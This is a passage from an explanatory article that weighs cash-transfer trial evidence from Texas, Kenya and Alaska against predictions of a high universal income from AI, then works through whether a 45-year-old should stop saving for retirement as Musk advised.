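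In 2024, the economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. Excluding the payments, their yearly income was about $1,500 lower, or 12 cents less for each dollar they received. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs. The reductions were small, and most recipients kept working.

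Later analyses of the same trial found that recipients reported less stress and were better able to afford food in the first year, but these gains later faded. The researchers found no clear improvement in physical health. Recipients spent more on food, rent and transport and gave more help to relatives, but their net worth did not clearly rise.

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly began a much larger trial in 2018, with about 23,000 recipients in 195 villages. It gave every adult in some villages about 75 cents a day for two years, and promised adults in others the same amount for 12 years. After roughly two years, neither group was working less overall. Many people had moved from paid jobs into running their own small businesses, such as shops. The payments gave poor people money to start those businesses, so they might affect well-paid workers in rich countries differently.

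Neither trial came close to testing a universal high income. A person could hardly live on $1,000 a month in Texas, and someone who quit a job would have to find another when the payments stopped. Also, when recipients worked fewer hours, the supermarket still opened and the buses still ran, because nearly everyone else in the city needed a wage. A trial that gave 1,000 people $100,000 a year for life would make quitting more attractive, but the rest of the city would still be working.

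Trials also get their money from outside, so the recipients in Texas did not pay higher taxes to fund the programme. There were also too few of them to push up rents across Houston. Alaska's dividend avoids some of these problems because it goes to everyone and has no end date. Marinescu and Damon Jones found that it did not reduce employment overall, though it increased part-time work by about 1.8 percentage points. But the dividend is far too small to replace a wage.

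If robots did all the necessary work, people could quit their jobs without reducing output, but until then quitting could do serious harm. Suppose a government began paying everyone $100,000 a year when robots could pack boxes but could not yet look after patients. Many nurses might leave, and hospitals would have to offer far higher pay to keep them. Output would fall while people had more money to spend, so prices would rise quickly. The payments would have to increase as machines became able to do more of the work, and no trial has tested how fast that increase should be.

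### Whether to stop saving for retirement

In January 2026, Musk advised people not to save for retirement, saying that saving will be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Saving for Retirement Would Be Irrelevant in 10-20 Years*. That condition is too weak, because robots could become better surgeons than people without retired people receiving any money as a result. Saving becomes pointless only if the prediction of a high income for everyone comes true before the saver retires.

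Nobody can know this in advance, so it makes sense to compare the cost of each mistake. For example, a 45-year-old woman might be able to save $500 a month until she is 65. If her investments earned 4% a year above inflation, they would then pay her about $1,110 a month for 20 years. Without them, she would live on a pension of $2,000 a month.

| What happens | If she saves | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
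| Everyone receives a high income by the time she retires | She has given up $500 a month for 20 years but retires in comfort | She has lost nothing |
| The economy continues much as it is now | She has about $3,110 a month | She has $2,000 a month |
| Machines do most work but no high income arrives | Her investments may be her main income | She may depend on a pension that a shrinking number of wage earners pay for |

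If she saves and Musk is right, she will have given up some holidays and restaurant meals during her working life, but if she doesn't save and he is wrong, she will have more than a third less income in retirement.

She can work out how sure of a high income she would need to be before following his advice. Suppose she has $4,000 a month to spend while working, and losing 10% of her spending would hurt equally at any income. Going from $4,000 to $3,500 for 20 years would then hurt about 30% as much as going from $3,110 to $2,000 for 20 years. If the first two rows of the table were the only possibilities, she should save unless she was at least 70% sure of a high income by 2046. Including the third row raises that figure, because investments in companies that own machines might grow most when wages collapse.

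She could also act on the prediction only in part. If she thought Musk had a one in three chance of being right, she could reasonably save a little less and spend the difference on a trip with her children. Borrowing heavily because she expects money to become worthless would be much riskier, particularly since the deflation Musk forecasts would make the loan harder to repay.

Even if AI brought abundance by 2036, many Americans would need savings for emergencies before then. Only 55% of adults in a Federal Reserve survey had saved enough for three months of expenses, and fewer than half could cover a $2,000 bill from savings, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*.

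The effect of waiting also depends on age. A 25-year-old who waited until 2036 to see whether Musk was right would still have 30 years to save, though the money would have less time to grow, while a 55-year-old would by then be 65.
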